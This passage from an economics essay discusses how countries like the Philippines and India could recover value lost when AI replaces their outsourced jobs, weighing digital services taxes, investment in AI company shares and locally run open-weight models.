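Most of these remedies assume that the AI companies are in the same country as the people who lose out. The Philippines and India can't rely on American taxes or an American wealth fund to support their call-centre and technology workers. If an American bank replaces a support team in Manila with AI agents, the Philippines loses the wages, the taxes on them and the foreign currency they brought in. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that labour-saving technology could undo much of what poorer countries gained from trade.

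These countries can tax what their own people spend on AI. Since June 2025 the Philippines has charged its 12% value-added tax on digital services from foreign companies. But businesses can usually reclaim such a tax, so it falls mostly on consumers and does little to recover the profit that goes abroad. Britain takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, and a government could apply a similar tax to AI models. But doing so risks American retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

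A country with savings can buy shares instead. Norway's wealth fund already owns part of most of the world's large listed companies, and since November any investor has been able to buy shares in Anthropic. So Norwegians would gain something if American AI companies captured most of the value. The countries with the most jobs at risk have much less money to invest.

Open-weight models are the cheapest protection for most of them. A company in Bengaluru can run one without paying a foreign provider for each token, train it on its own records and keep the results in India. Nadella's remedy may matter more there than in the United States, because a profitable Indian company pays Indian taxes and a foreign provider may pay very little. But the company probably has to import the chips it needs, and its customers in New York can download the same model and do the work themselves.
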